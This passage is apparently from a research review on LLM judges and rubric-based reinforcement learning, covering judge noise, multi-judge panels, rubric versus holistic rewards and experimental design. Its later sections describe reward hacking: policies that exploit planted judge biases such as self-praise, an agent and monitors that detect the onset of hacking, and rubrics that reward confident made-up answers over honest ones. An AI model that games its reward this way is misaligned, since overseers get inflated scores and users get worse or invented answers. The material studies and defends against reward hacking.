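Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, describe ROBIN-HOOD, a method that concentrates judge calls on the answers with the noisiest scores. It first grades every answer the same number of times, then gives each new call to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated score variance to calls so far. An answer whose scores have a variance of 4 ends up with about four times as many calls as one with a variance of 1.

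Saha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 answers by drawing from 30 stored ratings of each, and measured the largest error in any answer's average score. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the method's error was 0.265 with 50,000 calls, compared with 0.291 for 100,000 calls spread evenly. They conclude that the method roughly halves the number of calls needed. It did so in four of their eight settings, but in the other four its error with half the calls was 6% to 22% higher than the error from spreading all the calls evenly.

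The warm-up took about 20 calls per answer. With a shorter warm-up of about 11, nearly all the advantage was gone by 50,000 calls. The method therefore can't be used directly in GRPO, which normally grades each answer once and then discards it. A designer can still find the noisy criteria on a sample before training and repeat the calls only for those. If one of seven criteria causes nearly all the noise, grading it four times and the others once removes almost as much noise as grading all seven four times, and takes ten calls per answer instead of 28.

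High variance is a poor predictor of the judge's errors, though. Lail and Markham used a small model's score variance to decide how many calls to make to a larger one. This gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Calling GPT-5.4 mini eight times for every answer was more accurate and cost less.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Using several models helps less than the number of judges suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 short language-reasoning questions to nine models from seven families and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

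$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With that correlation, a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The nine-model majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

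Ambiguous questions explain only a little of this correlation, because the panel was worth just 2.7 votes even on questions where people broadly agreed. These tasks have a few fixed answers, and judges' errors may be less correlated when they grade open-ended writing.

### Training with two judges

*Judging the Judges* tests combinations of judges in training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts and rubrics, changing only the judge. They then tested the policies on the English questions in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Policies trained with one of five single judges scored from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap of 0.043 between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge.

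Averaging two judges' ratings did not beat the better judge alone, so the researchers developed RaRE, a method that combines the judges in two steps.

1. **Weight each judge by its certainty.** Each judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 5. The program reads the probabilities of the five ratings and calculates their mean $E$ and variance $V$. The judge's weight is $1/(1+V)$. A judge that is sure of a 4 has a weight of 1. If the other judge is split evenly between 2 and 4, its mean is 3, its variance 1 and its weight 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or 3.67.
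2. **Drop answers on which the judges disagree.** If their ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale's range, which is 1.2 points here, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average of the remaining answers in its group. The answer then has no effect on the update.

| Judges and reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
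| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, certainty weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, certainty weighting with dropping | 0.364 |

The best combination also scored highest when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the answers. This check matters because GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the original grader. The judge calls for the winning run cost $4.46. A run with the more expensive GPT-4o as its only judge cost $18.42 and scored 0.335.

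For the best pair, adding dropping to certainty weighting raised the score by 0.034, while switching from whole-number ratings to certainty weighting, with dropping in both runs, raised it by 0.069. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that dropping accounts for most of the improvement. The switch to certainty weighting also replaced rounded ratings with expected ones, so the finer scores may have helped more than the weights.

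The results are also sensitive to small changes. On half of the test questions, the best pair scored 0.235 with a cut-off of 25%, 0.365 with 30% and 0.337 with 35%. Changing the weight to the probability of the most likely rating, another measure of certainty, lowered the score on a 1,000-question sample from 0.336 to 0.214. Random variation between training runs could explain part of these changes, and the reported HealthBench confidence intervals account only for the sampling of questions.

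The science experiment used five training runs per method. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that plain averaging fails is stronger than the evidence for RaRE's exact recipe.

### Longer answers

Most of the single judges led the policy to write much longer answers. The table comes from the 1,000-question sample, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens.

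| Training judge | Average characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |

The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322 on the full test, which allowed 8,192 tokens, but did worse than the untrained model under the shorter limit. With GPT-4o mini as judge, a length penalty halved the average length without lowering the score.

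Combining judges does not reliably prevent them from overrating long answers. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, the best pair, each led to long answers when used alone. If both overrate a long answer, they agree, and the filter keeps it.

### What disagreement means

Two judges can disagree because their scores are noisy, because they apply different standards, or because a criterion is hard to apply. In RaRE, the judges seem to have disagreed about the dropped answers mainly because they applied different standards. In later runs that paired GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the filter removed 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed. If noise had caused the disagreements, each judge would have given the higher rating about half the time.

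One dropped answer concerned a child who refused to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Certainty weighting would not have corrected GPT-4o mini's high rating, because a judge must be nearly certain to give an expected rating of 4.99, and its weight would be at least 0.96. Dropping the answer avoided rewarding it, but also removed the penalty it should have received under the rubric.

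*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* shows how a badly worded criterion can cause disagreement. For each of 624 claims, six judges decided whether the cited source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, and a person settled those cases. Of the disagreements, 263 were about relevance, most often when a source covered the right topic but contradicted the claim.

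For example, one claim was that the Taylor series is a finite sum, and its cited source was a calculus textbook that defines the series as infinite. The source is relevant but doesn't support the claim. But the relevance prompt also included a question about whether the source provided "supporting information", so a judge could reasonably fail it on both relevance and support. Removing that question would remove the cause of the disagreement, whereas a majority vote would only select the more common interpretation of the prompt.

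The benchmark then compared eight judges with the human-reviewed labels. In those labels, 79.3% of sources were relevant, but the judges passed only 42.9% to 72.0%. Since all eight were too strict, averaging their verdicts would still pass too few. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores (0.67 and 0.65), but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of well-supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. More expensive judges weren't always better, as GPT-5-mini was the most accurate on relevance despite being the third-cheapest.

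Vague criteria seem to cause more disagreement than concrete ones. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two judges agreed most on the most concrete of four criteria and least on the most holistic. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 28% of verdicts for criteria that required critical analysis, but 14% to 15% for criteria that asked for a list or for depth. Neither paper tested whether rewriting the criteria would reduce disagreement, though Lin's exam judges agreed much more once they had the official answer.

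### More calls, another judge or a new rubric

To find the cause of a disagreement, a designer can have each judge regrade the disputed answers several times, one criterion at a time, and have experts label a sample.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's verdicts change from call to call on many criteria | Noise | Average more calls or use token probabilities |
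| Disputes or changing verdicts cluster on a few criteria | Unclear wording, overlap or a missing fact | Rewrite those criteria |
| Each judge is consistent, but one is stricter throughout | Different standards | Keep the judge that better matches the experts |
| The judges agree with each other but not with the experts | Shared bias or a faulty rubric | Correct the rubric, then try another judge |

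Rewriting is usually the easiest remedy to try, since the designer does it only once, while extra calls add computation for every answer. The last two rows require the expert labels because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, repeated calls can't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

An extra judge may also be more useful for checking the policy than as part of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with one judge and checking the policy with three stronger ones, counting a criterion as met only when all three agree. If the training reward rises while the stronger judges' score does not, the policy may be exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

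## Training with rubrics compared with training without them

Showing that a rubric caused a policy to improve requires training a second copy of the policy on the same prompts with a different reward. The choice of second reward determines what the comparison can show about judge noise.

### Rubrics and holistic ratings

The best-known comparison is by Gunjal and colleagues. For each of about 20,000 medical training prompts, GPT-4o wrote a rubric from the question and a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. o3-mini did the same for a science set of similar size. The policy was always Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The judge in the main runs was GPT-4o mini.

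They turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. With explicit aggregation, the judge decided separately whether the response met each criterion, and a program added up the weights of those it met. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. With implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

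Implicit aggregation worked best overall, raising scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond compared with a holistic rating. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 30% to 32.1% would count as 7%. A set of four generic criteria, including conciseness and factual accuracy, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The GPQA scores are averages over ten runs of the test with the options reordered, which captures variation in testing but not in training.

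A smaller experiment varied the rubric and the reference answer separately. The policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Every reward in the table was a single rating from 1 to 10, so each required the same number of judge calls.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
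| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points and the rubric alone added 8.1. A rubric written from the reference added 12.0, less than the 15.9 expected if the two gains simply added together. The two therefore seem to help partly in the same way, by giving the judge information about what a good answer to the question contains. When both rewards drew on a reference, the one with a rubric gained 4.2 points more.

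Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. In another of their tests, a policy with apparently the same set-up as the one that scored 35.9% scored 37.2%, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

### The claim about variance

The reduced variance that Gunjal and colleagues report is between policies trained with four different judges. The individual results show where it comes from.

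| Judge used in training | With rubrics | Holistic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The variance of the four scores is 1.4 with rubrics and 2.6 without them, but this difference depends entirely on the smallest judge. Without that judge, the holistic scores would span only 0.5 points and the rubric scores 2.9, reversing the conclusion. The table is better evidence that a rubric can compensate for a weak judge than that it makes judges interchangeable. Findings from other studies differ on how much the judge matters once the rubric is fixed. The policies in *Judging the Judges* varied considerably, while *QUBRIC* (2026) got comparable policies from three judges.

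Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether judges could distinguish roughly 3,000 clinician-approved answers from deliberately worsened copies. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size tested, and the smallest gained most. But neither experiment measured whether a judge would give an answer the same score when grading it again.

### Checklists and trained judges

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of feedback in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. They used direct preference optimization, so the checklist scores decided which answer in a pair the policy should prefer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Skywork is a reward model, a network trained on preference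 data to output a score directly.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 39.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |

The checklist beat the AI judge on every measure. Its lead was largest on InfoBench, which also grades answers against lists of requirements, and smaller on IFEval, where programs check the answers. The reward model Skywork did better than the checklist on the two benchmarks of general preference. Reward models like Skywork don't sample a written verdict, so they have little or no judge noise, yet Skywork did worse than the checklist on some other tests.

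Xu and colleagues' method, Rubric-ARM, trains both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it, starting each from Qwen3-8B. Training alternates between two phases. The first holds the rubric writer fixed and rewards the judge for choosing the answer that the preference data marks as better. The second holds the judge fixed and rewards the writer for rubrics that lead the judge to that answer.

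The judge scores a policy's answer by comparing it with the answer the policy gives at temperature zero. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons won by the answer being scored. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward and with RM-R1, a judge trained to reason before it chooses. The last column of the table is the mean of the three benchmarks' averages, which include scoring variants not shown here.

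| Reward | IFEval, strict | IFBench | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Average of the three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 28.2 | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| RM-R1 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 42.7 | 52.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 76.2 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 55.4 |

Programs check the answers on IFEval and IFBench, so a resemblance between the training rubrics and the test can't explain those gains. More accurate judging could explain them, since Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% accuracy on a set of judging benchmarks, while the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 averaged 59.4% and 61.7%. For this experiment, the paper reports one result per reward and no measurements of judge noise.

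Xu and colleagues do prove a theorem about variance, but it concerns the training of the judge and the rubric writer. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge chooses correctly with a given rubric $r$, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients that would make the judge's choice and the writer's rubric more likely. With the rubric held fixed, the variance of the judge's update is

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

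The variance of the writer's update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}_r(p\,u_r)$$

The second term arises because some rubrics lead to more correct choices than others. Under an assumption about the relative size of the two gradients, the writer's update has the higher variance, so Xu and colleagues train the judge first. Reversing the order lowered the judge's accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. The theorem helps in planning that training, but it doesn't cover how much the trained judge's scores vary when it grades the same answer again.

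### Adding a rubric to a reward with no judge noise

Two experiments compared a rubric with a score computed by a program. The program gives the same response the same score every time, so adding a judge can't reduce noise and may add some.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images as well as text, on three sets of visual questions. The baseline reward checked only the final answer. The rubric reward added criteria for intermediate facts, reasoning steps and instructions. Several frontier models drafted the rubrics, and a model trained as a grader applied them. On held-out data, the grader matched the frontier models' combined verdicts on 95.0% of criteria. The table gives averages over 15 benchmarks.

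| Training questions | Final answer only | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The policy scored 73.5 before training. The gains over the baseline are small but consistent. For every run, the developers reported the checkpoint that did best on these same 15 benchmarks, which probably raised the scores in both columns. The rubric reward also spread out close scores within a group and gave zero to answers that failed an essential criterion, so the criteria may not account for the whole gain.

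In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed those explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's meaning, naming the key entities, being specific, and being well formed. A fixed judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and a program combined the result with a retrieval score. The researchers trained the policy once with each reward, using 79,000 questions, and tested it on 9,000 others.

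| Reward | Groups with any difference in reward | Answer found in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded score with rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative. Almost the same share of groups gave a training signal in both, but only the policy trained with the rubric beat the original questions. The comparison with the found-or-not reward is less fair because training replaced tied groups with new ones only for the graded rewards.

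Training with the rubric also gave better results on tests that didn't use it. Scores were higher when a program checked whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. Two judges from other model families, without the rubric, also rated the final answers higher, at 0.755 on average compared with 0.743. The rubric's content may have helped because it doesn't depend on how many results the search returns. When Bansal and colleagues trained a policy to find answers in the top ten results and tested it on the top three, the policy without the rubric scored 3.0 points lower than one trained for the top three. With the rubric, the loss was at most 0.4 points.

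In both experiments, then, a policy improved after its reward gained a component that could only make it noisier.

### Rubric training without a rival reward

Some widely cited gains come from experiments that did not compare the rubric reward with another reward. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, with a single training run. GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the questions without seeing the source passage, and the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the answers using both the passage and the rubric.

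| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rubrics, same judge | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Training with the rubric reward raised the policy's score by 45.6 points on the test that resembled training and by an average of 5.1 points on the other four. The untrained policy scored about 25% on GPQA, which is what random guessing would give with four options per question. The gain on GPQA Diamond was 16 more correct answers out of 198. Supervised training on answers from the same documents reached 41.8% on the rubric test. Bhattarai and colleagues didn't run that policy on the outside benchmarks or train one with a holistic reward, so their results show that the rubric reward can train a policy but not that the rubric was the reason.

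Other studies compare one rubric with another. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 chat prompts with rubrics generated in four ways. GPT-4o wrote all the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B applied them. On the harder HealthBench questions, the untrained policy scored 25.6%. Rubrics written from the prompt alone gave the lowest score after training, 26.0%. The highest, 32.1%, came from asking GPT-4o for criteria in five roles, such as a user and a domain expert. *RubricArmor* (2026) also found differences between rubric generators after GRPO training. A rubric's content therefore matters a great deal, even when the judge and the yes/no format stay the same.

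### From a better policy to a less noisy reward

A better policy after training with a rubric does not show that the rubric made the reward less noisy. *Rate or Fate?* argues that a policy can improve under any reward that beats chance. A reward can also become more useful while its noise increases.

Suppose $\rho$ is the correlation, within a group, between an answer's true quality and the score it would average over many judge calls. If the noise is independent of quality, the correlation between quality and a single score is

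$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}}$$

A holistic judge with an SNR of 4 and a $\rho$ of 0.4 gives a reward that has a correlation of 0.36 with quality. A rubric judge with an SNR of 1 and a $\rho$ of 0.7 raises the correlation to 0.49. The rubric reward is noisier but follows quality more closely, so it should train the better policy.

A rubric can carry facts from a stronger model or a reference answer. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, training with rubrics written from a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% when the same model wrote the rubrics without one. The strength of the rubric writer mattered less. Rubrics that Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote without a reference still led to a score of 31.9%, eight points higher than training with holistic ratings. Qwen-7B-Instruct is related to the policy model and much weaker than GPT-4o, so outside knowledge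 is unlikely to explain most of that gain. Writing down what the question requires may have been enough to help the judge.

Gains from rubrics could come from extra judge calls. Checking ten criteria separately takes ten calls, which can average out noise even if the criteria are no better than a holistic prompt. Extra calls can't explain the gains from implicit aggregation, which made one call per answer, as the baseline did. Explicit aggregation checked every criterion separately and did worse overall. In other experiments, extra calls could still explain the gains, because the holistic judge rarely gets as many calls.

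In GRPO, extra spread between answers' rewards helps only if it breaks ties or grows faster than the noise. Bansal and colleagues tracked the share of groups whose answers received different rewards, but this measure can't show whether the extra spread helps, because random errors break ties too. Spread also changes during training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when groups lost their training signal, it was almost always because every answer met every criterion.

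Some of the measured gains may come from the test's resemblance to the training reward. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing. A policy may have learned to mention many separate points, which such a test rewards. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions fits this explanation, though those questions also test different skills. The problem is more obvious in *Autorubric*, where a policy's score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts. The test used the same kind of rubrics as training, and the developers had used those 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint.

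None of the comparisons in this section measured noise alongside policy results, which would help to settle the matter. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on scoring format, but those by Zhang and colleagues had no holistic reward. In the travel-planning runs, the rubric's scores were steadier for large groups, but this did not lead to a better policy. *Thomson* links the SNR to rising rewards but gives no figures.

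### An experiment that separates noise from content

A controlled experiment would vary the noise and the content of the reward independently. Suppose that, on the starting policy's answers, a holistic judge has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1 and the same judge with a task-specific rubric has an SNR of 4. Averaging four holistic calls per answer would raise the holistic SNR to 4, and adding random noise to the rubric scores would lower the rubric SNR to 1. If the rubric scores have a variance of 0.04 between answers and 0.01 from judge noise, the added noise needs a variance of 0.03.

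| | SNR of 1 | SNR of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | One call | Average of four calls |
| Task-specific rubric | One call plus added noise | One call |

The researchers train a separate policy for each cell. If the rubric helps only by reducing noise, the two policies in each column should end up equally good. If it helps only through its content, the rubric policies should be better than the holistic ones in both columns, and the added noise should make little difference. The judge should return a single rating from 1 to 10 in every cell to keep the format the same. Averaging breaks some ties, so the researchers should record the share of tied groups in each cell.

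Training with three more rewards would show where the rubric's content comes from: a holistic rating with a reference answer, a generic rubric, and a task-specific rubric that the policy's starting model writes without a reference answer. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, uses part of this design. It compares a judge with general scoring dimensions, one fixed rubric for the whole task, and a rubric for each paper. A separate run could then replace the single rating with a verdict on each criterion. Its control would be a holistic score averaged over the same number of judge calls.

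A comparison of training with and without rubrics should keep everything else fixed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good example of this kind of control, since it changes only the reward judge and compares every policy at step 800. Choosing the step in advance avoids the bias of picking each policy's best checkpoint by its test score.

The judge should regrade a sample of each policy's current answers at several fixed points in training. If the SNRs within a column diverge, the researchers can adjust the added noise or the number of calls. Grading reworded copies of the answers would show whether presentation variance differs too.

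The final test should not favour the policy trained with the rubric. Domain experts could compare pairs of answers without knowing which reward trained which policy. A cheaper option is a judge from another model family that sees no rubric, as in the search experiment, or a judge with a separate rubric. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) uses a separate rubric and treats scores within about 0.03 of each other as ties. At least one test should use questions whose answers a program can check.

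The experiment also needs repeated training runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two rewards, each reward needs about $16(s/\delta)^2$ runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. If the difference is 0.04, each reward needs four runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, but about 50 with the 0.071 that Zhang and colleagues found in their least stable case. Researchers could roughly estimate the standard deviation from a few pilot runs of one reward before paying for the rest.

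## When a consistent rubric rewards the wrong behaviour

A policy learns whatever behaviour the judge consistently rewards, even when the judge is wrong to reward it. The experiment with the word "python" suggested that reducing judge noise can make such behaviour easier to learn.

Suppose a rubric's scores have a between-answer variance of 0.04, all of it due to quality, and a judge-noise variance of 0.01. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 4. Now suppose the judge also adds 0.5 to any answer that ends with a reassuring phrase, and that half of the answers do, regardless of quality. This bonus adds 0.5² × 0.25, or 0.0625, to the between-answer variance. The SNR rises to about 10, but the correlation between a single score and quality falls from 0.89 to 0.60. Someone choosing between the two judges by SNR alone would pick the biased one.

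### A bias planted on purpose

In their June 2026 study of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trained policies with biases of this kind. Nobody can separate true quality, bias and noise in an ordinary judge's score, so they added a bias of known size:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

One judge graded each answer against the rubric to give $J_{\text{clean}}$. A second judge checked for a single superficial feature, and $b$ was 1 if it found the feature and 0 otherwise. The policy trained on $J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main runs. The researchers tracked $J_{\text{clean}}$ as a stand-in for quality, though it still contains the first judge's own biases.

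Four planted biases favoured specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. A Qwen3-4B policy was trained with each bias once on HealthBench and once on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, for eight runs in total.

Hacking appeared in six of them, where the biased reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which hacking began, defined as the point where both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had passed a threshold. The odds ratio measures whether the feature already tended to occur in successful answers during the first 60 steps, with a value of 1 meaning no association.

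| Dataset | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

On each dataset, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature it favoured was more closely associated with good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the two together. Six runs is a small sample, but the same ordering appeared with larger and smaller bonuses. If this pattern holds more widely, policies will tend to start with the biases that are hardest to tell apart from good work.

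In the two runs without hacking, the feature may have appeared too rarely for the policy to discover it in time. Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. The exception was layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean reward raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, three of the six hacked policies scored higher than policies trained on the same data without a planted bias. A general benchmark that relies on another model's preferences can therefore miss hacking.

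Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the start of hacking from training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a feature that the policy might be exploiting, and searched for the step at which that feature spread. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The layout run accounted for 82 of those steps, and the start of hacking in that run ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total, and monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

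### Criteria that an answer can meet on the surface

Ordinary judges have exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, it calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

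The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size, in which the answer met only part of the criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or made a related point instead. The proportions barely changed during training or between the two judges, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge. This stability suggests that the errors come from bias rather than noise. Splitting compound criteria into their parts might prevent some of these errors.

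A stronger judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. When the policy was trained with the stronger judge, graders that used the rubric still preferred its answers to the untrained model's, but graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

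Some rubrics require a conclusion that no honest answer can give. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the evidence doesn't support the requested answer. One task is to give a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents supplied report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%. An answer with this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents contain no such estimate scored 36.

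The test uses four models in turn. One writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Another reads the rubric and writes the highest-scoring answer it can. A third grades this answer and an honest one, and a fourth checks whether the second model's answer makes claims the evidence doesn't support. The rubric fails if that answer makes such claims and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

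Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the failure rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed a list of the claims the evidence permits never failed on those 45 tasks, so the tasks can be graded properly.

These rates depend heavily on which model makes the final check. With the same answers and scores, one model's failure rate was 33%, 67% and 76% under three different checkers. The experiment did not train a policy, and a strong model that can read the rubric may find weaknesses that a policy would not discover from rewards alone.

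Rubric quality also varies by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and on 27 tasks only some of the six failed. If a designer uses a failing rubric for a whole run, its fault becomes a constant bias.

This failure shows up as a high score for a claim the answer can't support. A designer can test for it before training by including unanswerable prompts and checking that an honest answer outscores a confidently invented one. *MetaRubric* (2026) builds a similar check into the reward by limiting the credit for a criterion according to how well the answer supports its content.

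### Criteria that every answer meets

A sound criterion can stop being useful as the policy improves. *EvoRubric* (2026) calls a criterion saturated when every response shows the desired behaviour. The responses then no longer differ on that criterion, but the judge still makes occasional mistakes.

If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of calls, whatever the answer, its noise is always 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If a share $q$ of answers meets the criterion, the spread is $(0.95-0.05)^2\,q(1-q)$.

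| Answers that meet the criterion | Spread | Noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.0475 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 0.073 | 0.0475 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.008 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

The judge is equally reliable in all three rows, so a reward that passed its noise test before training can fail it later because the policy has improved.

Kim and colleagues measured this loss of spread while deciding which prompts to make harder. When their larger model judged two answers to a prompt equal in quality, the policy's answers to that prompt averaged 91 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6.2. On other prompts, the average was 78 and the standard deviation 10.0. The share of prompts that were too easy in this sense was 8% for a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and 41% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

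A pass rate near 100% on a criterion, together with shrinking score differences within groups, indicates saturation. The average reward is misleading because it is highest when the training signal has nearly gone.

### Judges that share the same blind spots

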